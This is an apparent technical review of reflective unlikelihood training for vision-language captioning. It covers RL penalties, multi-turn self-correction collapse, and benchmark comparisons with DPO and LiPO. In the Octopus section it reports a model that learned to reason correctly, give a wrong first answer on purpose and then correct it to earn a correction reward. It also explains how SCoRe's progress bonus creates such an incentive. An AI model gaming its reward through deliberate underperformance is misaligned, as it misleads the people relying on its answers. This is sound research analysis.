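They present the lack of a reference model as an advantage, suggesting that training without a KL constraint helps to counteract hallucinations. This is plausible, since a penalty for moving away from a hallucinating model preserves some of that model's behaviour. But they offer it as speculation, and their ablation studies vary α, the score gap and the number of turns without testing the effect of a KL constraint.

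### Penalties in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning offers a cleaner test of the effect of penalties alone. A program can check answers to mathematics problems, so developers can let a model attempt each problem several times and reward or penalise every attempt. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using eight attempts at each of 7,500 problems. It trained one version of the model only by rewarding right answers and another only by penalising wrong ones.

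| Training | Problems solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Both, with right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Training with penalties alone did almost as well as PPO when the model had a single attempt at each problem. It also preserved the variety of solutions, which training on right answers alone reduced.

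This result differs from the three-answer example, where penalising B mainly helped C, because reinforcement learning keeps drawing new answers and penalises whichever wrong ones appear. If A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and each wrong draw reverses the ordinary likelihood gradient, the average update is (+0.16, −0.10, −0.06). C no longer gains, and the update is the same as one that directly raises the probability of A.

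The result therefore depends on a checker that catches every kind of wrong answer, which is easy to build for mathematics but hard to build for captions. Reflective unlikelihood training uses a fixed set of captions, at most three per dialogue, so probability can shift to a hallucination that nobody has scored. Even in mathematics, training on wrong answers alone made the model worse after hundreds of updates, but keeping a small weight on right answers avoided this problem.

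Displacement also occurs in GRPO, an algorithm that weights each attempt by its reward minus the average for the same problem, divided by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a model a single update on one problem, measured the likelihood of the right answers, then reset the model for the next problem. For many problems the right answers became barely more likely, and for some they became less likely.

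Gains were smallest when the wrong attempts were nearly right, for example when a correct result was in the wrong format. This is a concern when penalising whole captions, since most bad captions are mostly right. Yet removing the penalties lowered average performance by 1.3%, so Deng and colleagues reduce the penalty only on the tokens that do most to hold back the right answers. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) analyses the same problem in agents that use search tools. According to the paper, the harm grows when wrong answers are improbable, as Ren and Sutherland found, and when they resemble right ones, as Razin and colleagues found.

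These one-step calculations don't establish what a penalty does over a whole training run. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the answers a model gave at the end of DPO and checked, at earlier points in training, whether each half of the loss was pushing the model towards them. On questions from a different dataset, the push against dispreferred answers at first moved the model away from its final answers and later towards them, while the push for preferred answers did the reverse. On questions like those in training, most of the push towards the final answers came from the preferred answers.

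### Is reward-weighted unlikelihood a form of preference optimisation?

Wei and colleagues describe their method as "free-form preference optimization" that unifies approaches such as DPO and LiPO. Each multi-turn dialogue in their training data presents captions from worst to best, with the earlier captions and feedback as context, so the model learns to produce a better caption after a worse one. They argue that this sequence implicitly establishes an order of preference. They add that the format works with pairs, longer lists, numerical scores and written criticism.

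They concede that, unlike DPO and LiPO, the method "does not propagate gradients to the remaining negative samples". This concession matters more than they allow. For a two-turn dialogue in which caption B comes first and caption A second, the objective contains

- p(B | image, question), in the terms for the first turn;
- p(A | image, question, B, feedback), in the terms for the second.

No term in the loss compares A and B as answers to the same question in the same context. In DPO, the push on B depends on how likely A has become. Here, the push on B's logits at the first turn depends only on B's own score and probability, and would be the same without the second turn. Nothing in this dialogue directly raises the probability of A as a first answer either. The first turn resembles the bare penalty in the three-answer example, where C gained the most.

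Two points partly support calling the objective preference optimisation. First, the dataset has more dialogues than images, so some images must appear more than once. If one dialogue contains only the best caption and another starts with the worst, the objective acts on both captions in the same context, and the pushes combine as in the example. Second, Wei and colleagues' description leaves open whether they divide each score by the highest in its dialogue. If they do, a caption's weight depends on the other captions' scores, though still not on their probabilities. The term fits GRPO better. GRPO centres every reward on the other answers to the same prompt, and Deng and colleagues prove that with right-or-wrong rewards it amounts to preference optimisation between the group of right answers and the group of wrong ones.

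Whether reward-weighted unlikelihood counts as preference optimisation also depends on how broadly one uses the term. Research on ranking has long included pointwise methods, which fit a score for each item separately, alongside pairwise and listwise ones. Reward-weighted unlikelihood could count as pointwise, but Wei and colleagues call it listwise, which the loss does not support. If preference optimisation includes any training on data that someone has ranked, then it also includes ordinary fine-tuning on the best caption of each image, and the term loses most of its meaning. "Reward-weighted imitation with a penalty" would describe the objective better.

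## Response collapse in multi-turn training

Most of the dialogues in reflective unlikelihood training open with a poor caption. Wei and colleagues use the penalty largely to stop the model from learning to write poor first captions itself. They call this failure behavioural collapse, a term they take from Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024). *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* used the term for almost the opposite problem, in which a model gives its best answer at once and then barely revises it.

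Poor first answers affect every user, while a model's failure to revise its answer affects only those who ask for another try and get the same mistake.

### Learning to open with a poor answer

Take a two-turn dialogue about the beach photograph. The first answer, B, mentions birds. The user objects that there are none, and the second answer, A, mentions waves instead. Supervised fine-tuning with equal weight on both turns minimises

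−log p(B | image, question) − log p(A | image, question, B, feedback).

The term for B trains the model to invent the birds, even though the term for A trains it to correct that mistake afterward. Suppose that at the first turn "birds" has a probability of 0.67, "waves" 0.24 and "people" 0.09. A step of size 1 on the term for B changes these to 0.77, 0.16 and 0.07. The term for A does not directly counteract this change, because it applies only once B and the objection are in the context.

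With enough training, the model's first answers would come to resemble those in the data. With equal weights, a model trained on Wei and colleagues' dialogues would learn to give a bad first answer about two-thirds of the time, unless the image or the question revealed which kind of dialogue it was in.

In *Bridging Modality Disconnect in Self-Reflection via Closed-Loop Visually Grounded Verification*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained multimodal models on data of this kind. Their model, MIRROR, answers a question, reviews its answer, uses a tool to mark the relevant parts of the image, and answers again. They kept only multi-turn dialogues in which the score rose at every turn, so the first answer always had room for improvement, and they gave every turn equal weight. They also mixed in questions with direct answers. The table shows how the mixture affected Qwen2.5-VL-7B's final answers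 on MM-Vet, a general test of multimodal ability.

| Share of multi-turn dialogues in the training data | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 56.6 |
| 50% | 55.9 |
| 60% | 60.3 |
| 75% | 66.7 |
| 100% | 58.8 |

Adding some direct answers to the training data raised the score a great deal, which fits the idea that a model trained on multi-turn dialogues alone learns poor openings. But the score did not rise steadily with the share of direct answers, and even the model trained only on multi-turn dialogues scored slightly higher than the original model.

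Another of their results is more suggestive. MIRROR took a second look at about a fifth of the MM-Vet questions. Its first answers to those questions were right 28.5% of the time, compared with 43% for the original model when prompted to follow the same procedure. MIRROR then corrected nearly all its mistakes, so 94% of its final answers were right, compared with 56.5% for the original. Zhang, Wu and colleagues see the many wrong first answers as a sign that MIRROR takes a second look when it needs one, but a model that had learned to give a wrong answer first and then correct it would produce the same pattern. The evidence is weak either way, because the subset contains only questions where MIRROR looked again, and those are more likely to be ones it first got wrong. The gap in first answers is also only about six questions, since MM-Vet has 218 in total.

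A poor first answer may do harm even if the model corrects it one turn later, because the model reads its earlier answers as context and false text easily misleads multimodal models. In the *MM-Snowball* dialogues, a user's false claim about the image brought LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy close to zero within a few turns. The test did not measure the effect of a model's own mistakes, but if no one corrects it, a model that has wrongly mentioned birds could well go on to describe their colour.

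### Answering once and barely revising

Kumar and colleagues studied text-only models that solve a problem and then get a second attempt. Before the second attempt, the model is told that its solution might contain an error. The instruction is the same whether the solution was right or wrong, so the model has to determine which. On 500 competition mathematics problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.6% on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second, because it often replaced right answers with wrong ones.

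Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning on pairs of the model's own solutions, a wrong one followed by a right one. The model scored 52.4% on its first attempt and 54.2% on its second. They then added pairs in which both solutions were right, to discourage needless changes. The resulting model scored 55.0% on both attempts and never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one.

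Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the second answer had a similar result. Accuracy rose at both attempts, but the gap between them did not grow. The reward explains why. In the beach example, two sequences end with a correct answer:

- "birds", then "waves";
- "waves", then "waves" again.

When only the second answer is rewarded, repeating a correct answer and correcting a wrong one both earn 1, so the reward does not favor revision. On the training problems, a large model can learn to answer correctly the first time. Repeating that answer is then the safest second move, since changing it could only make it wrong. If the model's first answer on a new image is wrong, this habit leads it to repeat the mistake. Rewarding both answers does not help, because giving the correct answer twice then earns 2, while a successful revision earns only 1.

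The same thing can happen with images. Tang, Yin and Durrett (2026), in *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to find paths through mazes. After each proposal, the model saw its path drawn on the map and could revise it. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on examples with revisions. Revising then raised its accuracy by 11 points, to 40.8%, on mazes larger than those in training. They next used reinforcement learning with GRPO, rewarding only the final path. The model stopped revising its first proposal, and its accuracy on the larger mazes fell to 36.0%. The same training did not have this effect on a 3B model that pointed at items in tables and charts.

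Training on single answers can also make a model repeat itself. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a text-only model on mathematics problems with one attempt each, then allowed it up to five attempts, asking it to try again after each wrong answer. In about 70% of the cases where it never succeeded, it gave the same wrong answer all five times. Repetition is less common overall, since this figure counts only failures, but the share of distinct answers also fell after training, from 78.0% to 65.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model and from 38.0% to 15.4% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The two models were trained with different algorithms.

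They attribute the repetition to reinforcement learning concentrating probability on a few answers. If a model draws two answers independently, the probability that they match is the sum of the squared probabilities. If "birds", "waves" and "people" have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the probability of a match is 0.51. If training sharpens these to 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, the probability of a match rises to 0.90. This explains why a model that ignores the request to try again repeats itself, but not why it ignores the request.

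### How the remedies treat the first answer

Wei and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues on poor first answers, but the collapse that Kumar and colleagues describe leaves first answers as good as before or better. The difference matters because a remedy for one failure can cause the other. Wei and colleagues also describe the earlier method as mainly supervised fine-tuning, whereas Kumar and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning because supervised fine-tuning had not worked.

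SCoRe, the method Kumar and colleagues developed, has two stages. The first trains the model to give correct second answers while a strong KL penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the base model. This stops the model from scoring well by perfecting the first answer and copying it. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress,

α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of α above 1. With α = 2, and leaving out the KL penalty, the rewards are:

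| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

For any α above 1, a mistake followed by a correction earns more than two right answers. If training judges the first answer by this total, the model has an incentive to get it wrong on purpose. That apparently did not happen in SCoRe, where first-attempt accuracy on the mathematics problems was the same with and without the bonus:

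| Training | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| SCoRe without its first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% |

With SCoRe, a second attempt raised accuracy by 4.4 points instead of lowering it by 11.2. Most of that change came from leaving right answers alone. The share of problems where revision spoiled a right answer fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share where it fixed a wrong one rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. Training on single answers produced the best first answers, but it beat SCoRe by only nine problems. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, SCoRe raised second-attempt accuracy from 56.7% to 64.6%, but first-attempt accuracy fell slightly, from 53.7% to 52.4%. Training a model to keep revising therefore does not necessarily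 improve its first answers.

Rewarding correction gave a multimodal model an incentive to fail first. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-8B write an answer, a special marker and then a second answer in one output. When they rewarded only the final answer, accuracy before and after the marker stayed nearly identical. To encourage revision, they then tried a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.75 for being right twice. After about 200 steps, the model began to reason correctly, state a wrong first answer anyway, and then fix it, producing the poor first answers that Wei and colleagues wanted to avoid.

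Octopus, the method Ding and colleagues propose, trains a model to correct answers before training it to answer directly. In the first stage, the reward trains only the second answer, with the first serving as context. A KL penalty keeps the model's distribution over first answers close to the reference model's. In the second stage, the reward also trains the first answer, but only if both answers are right or both are wrong. If the first is wrong and the second right, the sequence earns a high reward, which would reinforce the wrong first answer if the model were trained on the whole sequence.

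Models correct their own wrong answers too rarely to learn from these corrections unless training supplies more examples. When Ding and colleagues appended "Wait" to the output of an existing reasoning model, the model changed a wrong answer to a right one in only 0.3% of cases. They therefore create more examples by recombining the model's own outputs. Eight outputs for a question give 64 pairings of a first and a second answer, which they use to fill out a training group of 16 that balances successes and failures. The table gives average scores over seven benchmarks and the score on one of them, HallusionBench. GSPO is a variant of GRPO.

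| Training | Average | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2 | 58.8 |
| GSPO with 16 outputs per question | 70.7 | 62.5 |
| Octopus | 71.7 | 64.2 |
| Octopus without its first stage | 69.8 | 63.0 |
| Octopus without recombined pairs | 67.4 | 62.0 |

GSPO alone produced most of the improvement, though Octopus took only 72% as much training time per step as GSPO. Removing the recombined pairs lowered scores more than removing the stage that trains correction first. These scores are for final answers only, so they do not measure how good the first answers had become.

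RISE, a text-only method by Qu and colleagues, weights each answer's likelihood by its exponentiated reward, so the model learns to imitate wrong answers less strongly than right ones. Wei and colleagues say that centring these rewards prevents poor first answers, although Qu and colleagues introduced centring for a different purpose. The training data probably helps more than the centring does, because Qu and colleagues replace the model's attempts with better answers, usually from a stronger model.

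First answers held up on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After initial fine-tuning, Llama2-7B got 32.9% right at the first turn, and two rounds of RISE raised this to 37.3%. The accuracy of a majority vote over its answers from five turns rose from 39.2% to 55.0%. A vote over five independent first answers reached 51.0%, so revision added something beyond extra attempts. On harder competition problems, both kinds of vote reached 10.4%, so revision added no such benefit. Mistral-7B's first-turn accuracy on those problems fell slightly, from 7.5% to 6.7%. When Qu and colleagues compared weighted with unweighted training, the benefit of weighting appeared at later turns, so weighting may not be what kept first answers good.

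The RISE paper also predicts that the method will encourage hallucination when a model lacks the knowledge a question requires, because earlier attempts give the model more misleading patterns to follow. This warning applies to images too. When the image encoder has missed a small detail, asking the model to look again may only produce another guess.

Reflective unlikelihood training acts more directly against poor first answers, since its penalty lowers the probability of low-scoring captions. It has no comparable safeguard against a failure to revise, because the later turns teach revision by imitation. Kumar and colleagues found that a text-only model fine-tuned by imitation became better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones. Wei and colleagues' dialogues also come from a fixed set of captions, so the same mismatch could arise. Their model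 has an easier task, though, because feedback from a critic identifies its errors.

Tang and colleagues take the simplest approach. When they fine-tune on dialogues that begin with a deliberate error, they compute the loss only on the turns after it. They use separate one-turn examples to teach the model to answer correctly on the first try. During reinforcement learning, they pick a random turn in each dialogue and train only on that turn and the ones after it. In a three-turn dialogue, this covers the first turn a third of the time, the second two-thirds and the last every time. They also restart some dialogues from stored failures and reward partial progress.

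The full method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the larger mazes from 26.0% with ordinary GRPO to 39.2%, and on unfamiliar pointing tasks from 40.0% to 45.7%. Random masking alone raised the maze score to 28.6% but lowered the pointing score to 37.5%. Used alone, restarting from stored failures made the pointing model stop after a single answer. The results therefore support the combination more than any single part.

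### Is leaving the first answer out enough?

If the only aim is to avoid imitating a poor first answer, nobody needs a penalty. Leaving that answer out of the loss is enough. The beach example shows the difference. Here is the effect of one step of size 1 at the first turn, with the plain unlikelihood loss as the penalty:

| Treatment of the first answer, "birds" | birds | waves | people |
|---|---|---|---|
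| Imitate it | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Leave it out | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Penalise it | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

Leaving a bad caption out of training does no harm, but it also leaves the model's existing habit in place. Penalising the caption teaches the model that it is bad for this image and, if the penalty is weighted by reward, how bad it is. This helps most when the caption contains a mistake the model often makes. But the penalty can still make correct words less likely, or make the model favour another false object.

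Training on good examples can make up for some of what omission lacks. Wei and colleagues could present the good caption of every image as a one-turn dialogue, which would directly teach the model to give a good first response, while the longer dialogues taught it to revise. This would not target the model's own frequent mistakes as the penalty does, though raising the likelihood of "waves" would indirectly lower that of "birds".

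The closest test of omission comes from text-only reinforcement learning. In *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K. One version had a single attempt at each problem during training, while others could try again after being told they were wrong. All versions did about equally well when tested with up to eight turns, but the multi-turn versions did worse when each attempt had to start afresh. This second test allowed eight attempts at temperature 0, which should make all eight practically identical, so it effectively measured the quality of first answers.

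The likely cause is the reward, which was 1 for any dialogue that ended with the right answer, however many turns it took, and so did little to encourage a correct first answer. Liu, Song and colleagues then updated the model only on the last answer of each dialogue, to avoid reinforcing earlier mistakes. This did not close the gap, and the model did somewhat worse than when they trained on every answer, possibly because training only on the last answer removes the penalty for wrong first answers in dialogues that never succeed.

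Giving a smaller reward for later success did narrow the gap. The reward was 1 for success at the first turn, 0.63 at the second and 0.5 at the third. This suggests that training needs an incentive specific to first answers, though not necessarily an unlikelihood penalty. The evidence is limited to one small model and one set of problems.

Liu, Wang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about multi-turn training. Their model learned only from requests to try again, solved up to 14% more problems over several turns and kept its single-turn accuracy. The disagreement is partly about the comparison, as Liu, Song and colleagues object that earlier work let multi-turn models see their previous mistakes during testing, while single-turn models had to make independent attempts. As a remedy, both groups propose smaller rewards for later success. Liu, Wang and colleagues also propose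 a penalty for repeating an answer.

In its second stage, Octopus omits a wrong first answer from training if the model then corrects it. If the second answer is also wrong, the low reward makes both answers less likely. Ding and colleagues did not test the effect of this penalty separately.

Wei and colleagues do not compare their penalty with omitting poor first answers in their main results either. Setting α to zero would not be a fair substitute, because the likelihood term would still train the model to imitate poor captions. A direct test would train two models on the same dialogues and one-turn examples, one with the first-turn penalty and the other with poor first answers left out, and compare their first captions of new images.

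## Evidence on first-turn quality

Wei and colleagues penalise low-scoring captions mainly to keep a model from producing one on the first turn, and their model's first captions did improve after training. On DetailCaps, first captions from the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.22 on CAPTURE before training and 54.29 afterwards. With 4,870 images, a three-point gap is too large to be sampling noise, although they report no repeated training runs.

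About two-thirds of the training dialogues open with the worst caption, so the model clearly did not learn to imitate those openings. It is less clear whether the unlikelihood penalty prevented this, because the paper gives no separate first-turn score for a model trained on the same dialogues without the penalty.

### Two more attempts

The model wrote a caption, a critic scored it and explained what was wrong, and the model tried again. Wei and colleagues repeated the critique and revision once more. They used two critics, GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic, an open model trained to judge other models' answers. The table gives CAPTURE scores for the original and the trained 13B model.

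| Caption | Original, LLaVA-Critic | Trained, LLaVA-Critic | Original, GPT-4o | Trained, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51.22 | 54.29 | 51.22 | 54.29 |
| Second | 52.25 | 54.68 | 52.28 | 55.41 |
| Third | 53.85 | 54.73 | 53.90 | 55.55 |

The trained model's first caption scores higher than the original model's third, whether the feedback comes from LLaVA-Critic or GPT-4o. Training helps most when a user asks for only one caption, because its advantage shrinks from 3.07 points on the first caption to 0.88 with LLaVA-Critic and 1.65 with GPT-4o on the third.

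With LLaVA-Critic, two revisions added 2.63 points to the original model's score and only 0.44 to the trained model's. The trained model may have gained less because its better first captions left fewer mistakes to correct, or because it has partly stopped revising, which is the second kind of response collapse.

With GPT-4o as the critic, the trained model reached 55.55, which is evidence against a ceiling at 54.73 and shows that the model can still revise. But under both critics, nearly all of its improvement came with the second caption, and the third added only 0.05 or 0.14. The original model gained more from its second revision than from its first. So the trained model seems to revise once and then nearly stop, even though 3,795 of its training dialogues had three turns.

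*ReCrit* (2026), which trains models to respond to a critic on scientific questions, counts useful corrections separately from right answers that the model abandons under criticism, because the two can cancel out in an average. Wei and colleagues report neither count, so their average gain of 0.44 could mean that most captions stayed the same or that many improved while others got worse.

The original model's gains were also oddly similar with the two critics, at 2.63 and 2.68 points, which suggests that they owed little to the quality of the feedback. Perhaps the model just wrote more each time. *The Devil is in the EOS* shows how much length alone can raise CAPTURE. Its simplest baseline stopped BLIP-2, an older captioning model, from ending its captions early. On one set of photographs, the captions grew from about 12 words to 41 and CAPTURE rose from 32.4 to 42.1, while GPT-4's rating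 of their coherence fell from 3.2 to 2.2 out of 5. LLaVA's captions are much longer to begin with, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but Wei and colleagues do not report caption lengths.

In one dialogue printed by Wei and colleagues, the original LLaVA-1.5 describes a bathroom, and LLaVA-Critic flags the second caption for leaving out a floor mat. The third caption adds one, which the critic then flags as not visible. Wei and colleagues present this as LLaVA's failure to use feedback, but the model had followed the critic's feedback. Scores for later captions therefore partly reflect the quality of that feedback.

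In the second, the trained model describes a cat on a window sill but also mentions a dining table, a chair, a bowl and an apple that are not in the image. After feedback it removes all four and adds a bag of crisps that the critic had pointed out. The third caption mostly adds remarks about the bond between people and their pets, and the critic raises its score from 90 to 95. This fits the averages, since the first revision is useful and the second adds little about the image.

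### More complete captions, or fewer false ones?

The main results cover both sizes of LLaVA-1.5. On DetailCaps, the score reported for the trained 13B model is for its third caption with LLaVA-Critic. Wei and colleagues do not say how many turns they used on each of the other tests. The three HallusionBench scores are the share of all questions answered correctly, the share of images with every question answered correctly, and the share of questions answered correctly for every version of the image.

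| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetailCaps, CAPTURE | 51.03 | 52.89 | 51.23 | 54.73 |
| DetailCaps, precision | 67.27 | 66.81 | 66.26 | 64.74 |
| DetailCaps, recall | 42.19 | 45.69 | 43.77 | 49.10 |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with hallucinations | 61% | 53% | 58% | 52% |
| MMHal-Bench, score from 0 to 6 | 2.02 | 2.51 | 2.35 | 2.61 |
| HallusionBench, questions | 35.65 | 38.70 | 43.85 | 51.00 |
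| HallusionBench, images | 17.92 | 19.65 | 20.81 | 22.83 |
| HallusionBench, all versions | 11.21 | 14.29 | 14.95 | 20.00 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 60.2 | 60.7 | 66.95 | 67.6 |

On DetailCaps the whole improvement comes from recall. Precision fell for both models, so a larger share of what they wrote had no match in the reference captions. By a rough calculation, for every 100 objects, attributes and relations in the references, the 13B model's captions matched about 44 before training and added about 22 that had no match. After training they matched about 49 and added about 27, so they gained almost as many unmatched elements as matched ones.

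Some of those unmatched elements will be true details that the references omit. Still, Wei and colleagues say their method reduces hallucinations on this benchmark, but the results show lower precision, the part of the score most closely related to hallucination.

MMHal-Bench measures hallucination more directly, and both models improved on it. One model's hallucination rate fell from 61% to 53%, and the other's from 58% to 52%. But the benchmark has only 96 questions, so these drops amount to about eight and six answers, and either could be due to chance.

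The gain on HallusionBench is larger, especially for the 13B model, whose score rose from 43.9% to 51.0%. The questions have yes/no answers, so random guessing would score about 50%, barely below the trained model. The lower starting score suggests a systematic bias, perhaps towards "yes", and correcting such a bias would raise the score without any improvement in vision. The share of questions answered correctly for every version of the image rose from 15% to 20%. This is better evidence of improved vision, because a model biased towards one answer often fails when an edit to the image changes the correct answer. The trained 7B model still scores well below InstructBLIP, an earlier model that answered 45.3% of the questions correctly.

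Wei and colleagues also built their own test, GAPE, in which GPT-4o rates captions out of 100. The 7B model rose from 75.2 to 80.9 and the 13B model from 77.4 to 82.5. More than half of each gain came from the category for avoiding invented content, which they credit to the penalty. But that category is worth 40 of the 100 points. The 13B model gained 7.1% of the points available there, only slightly more than the 6.1% it gained for correctness. The 13B model's coherence score fell slightly, from 9.81 to 9.70 out of 10.

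GAPE uses the same five criteria, in the same proportions, as the score used to select and weight many of the training captions. GPT-4o was also a judge in training. High GAPE scores therefore show that the model learned to produce what GPT-4o scores highly, and a different judge might have given lower scores.

A less familiar test used image encoders instead of language-model judges. DALL-E 3, an image generator, drew a picture from each caption, and the encoders measured how closely it resembled the original photograph. Similarity rose slightly with all three encoders, from 67.4 to 67.9, from 40.6 to 42.2 and from 41.0 to 42.1.

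Wei and colleagues print a few first captions side by side. For a photograph of a deer, the original model's caption includes several birds that aren't there, some perched on a fence. The trained model's caption mentions no birds, but it places the deer in a park, a field and a forest, describes it twice as standing in front of a tree, and describes the setting three times as peaceful. This caption avoids the hallucination but is somewhat less well written, and CAPTURE does not measure writing quality.

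### What people preferred

The version of the paper published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) includes a human study that the earlier preprint lacks. Six annotators used the GAPE criteria to rank anonymous captions that three 13B models wrote for 119 images. The third model was Volcano, an earlier multimodal model trained to revise its answers using its own feedback.

| Model | Average rank | Ranked first | GAPE score |
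|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.46 | 15.1% | 77.4 |
| Volcano | 2.01 | 35.3% | 78.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with reflective unlikelihood | 1.53 | 63.9% | 82.5 |

The first-place percentages add up to 114%, so the study must have allowed ties. They correspond to 136 first places across 119 images: 18, 42 and, for the trained model, 76. Even if every tie involved the trained model, it came first alone on at least 59 images, about half. This clear preference is probably the strongest evidence that the captions improved overall.

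The study is weaker evidence about first answers. Wei and colleagues do not specify which turn the captions came from, and if they came from the third, the model had outside help that LLaVA-1.5 may not have had. The annotators also gave one overall ranking under criteria that reward both detail and accuracy, so the study does not measure hallucination separately. It included no model trained with DPO or LiPO.

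Wei and colleagues use the same study to argue that GAPE is reliable, because people and GPT-4o put the three models in the same order. With three models, a random ordering would match one time in six.

### Against DPO and LiPO

The comparison with preference training uses only the 13B model. For DPO, Wei and colleagues paired the best and worst captions in each multi-turn dialogue, and for LiPO they used every possible pair. GAVIE is another hallucination test, and the scores here are for accuracy.

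| Model | DetailCaps | HallusionBench | GAVIE | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51.22 | 24.43 | 5.65 | 66.95 |
| with DPO | 50.53 | 25.61 | 5.28 | 66.2 |
| with LiPO | 52.31 | 25.04 | 6.27 | 69.5 |
| with reflective unlikelihood | 54.73 | 31.28 | 6.86 | 67.6 |

Reflective unlikelihood scores highest on three of the four tests. LiPO leads by 1.9 points on the fourth, LLaVA-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates general answer quality. DPO scores below the original model on every test except HallusionBench.

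The trained model's 54.73 on DetailCaps is for its third caption, while the original model's 51.22 is for its first. The DPO and LiPO scores are presumably for first captions too. The trained model's first caption scores 54.29, and using that score reduces its lead over DPO from 4.20 points to 3.76 and over LiPO from 2.42 to 1.98. So the trained model already had most of its advantage on this test at the first turn.

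The extra turns matter more for judging which system gives the best final answer. With two rounds of comments from LLaVA-Critic, the original model scored 53.85 without further training, higher than LiPO. A model trained with LiPO might also improve with a critic's help, but Wei and colleagues do not report that test, nor do they give first-turn scores for the other three benchmarks.

The HallusionBench column has a problem of its own. The trained model's 31.28 is the average of its three scores in the main results: 51.00, 22.83 and 20.00. The same calculation for the original model gives (43.85 + 20.81 + 14.95)/3 = 26.54, not 24.43. If 26.54 is right, the gain from reflective unlikelihood falls from 6.85 points to 4.74. It also changes the picture for the other methods:

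| Method | Change from 24.43 | Change from 26.54 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +1.18 | −0.93 |
| LiPO | +0.61 | −1.50 |
| Reflective unlikelihood | +6.85 | +4.74 |

Preference training would then have made the model slightly worse on HallusionBench. Reflective unlikelihood leads DPO by 5.67 points either way. The original model's GAVIE score also differs, at 5.65 here and 5.49 in the main results. If that is an error, it works against the new method. Both mismatches could come from running the tests a second time. If so, scores vary by a point or two between runs, and the small differences among the original model, DPO and LiPO on HallusionBench mean very little.

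The main results also include LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues trained with RLHF. Wei and colleagues found that the 7B version hallucinated in 76% of its MMHal-Bench answers, compared with 68% for the fine-tuned model it started from. It also scored lower than that model, 1.67 against 1.88, whereas Sun and colleagues had reported a rise from 1.8 to 2.1. The two groups may have used different versions of GPT-4 as the judge. The benchmark is small, and this conflict is another reason not to give much weight to differences of a few tenths of a point.

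### How strong should the penalty be?

Wei and colleagues tested penalty strengths (α) from 0 to 10 on DetailCaps and HallusionBench. Setting α to 0 removes the penalty and leaves only the reward-weighted likelihood, so this comparison is their closest test of the penalty by itself. The best value was 10, which suggests that having a penalty is better than having none.

Ten was also the highest value tested, so the best value could be 15 or 50, or scores could drop sharply just beyond 10. The minimum score gap between the best and worst captions of an image has the same limitation, since 4 points was both the best setting and the largest in the tested range of 1 to 4. A stricter minimum also leaves fewer images to train on, so this test varied the amount of data along with the contrast between captions.

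A high α may help partly because it cancels the imitation of poor captions, but leaving those captions out of the loss would also prevent that imitation. A larger α also increases the gradients from poor captions, so the model takes bigger steps unless the optimiser rescales them. This could matter in a run of fewer than 1,400 updates.

Wei and colleagues present this experiment as a study of poor first answers, but they do not report scores separately for each turn. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a model with a weak penalty gives a worse first caption or gives an equally good one and revises it less well. It is still unclear how much the penalty improves the first answer.

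### What else differed

Reflective unlikelihood training and the two preference methods used captions from the same collection, but the loss was far from the only difference:

| | Reflective unlikelihood | DPO and LiPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 10,065 dialogues by the separate counts | 6,416 pairs for DPO, about 14,000 for LiPO |
| Best captions used alone as first answers | 3,649 | None |
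| Critic's explanations | In dialogues scored by a model | None |
| Order of captions | Worst to best, each in the context of the last | Compared as separate answers |
| Role of the score | Weights both likelihood and penalty | Decides which caption is better |
| KL constraint | None | Built into the loss |

Wei and colleagues paired captions from the same dialogue, so a dialogue with two captions yields one pair, one with three yields up to three, and one with a single caption yields none. Preference training as they describe it therefore excluded the 3,649 one-turn dialogues, which are the most direct examples of a good first answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best caption of every image would measure how much these examples help, but the comparison does not include it.

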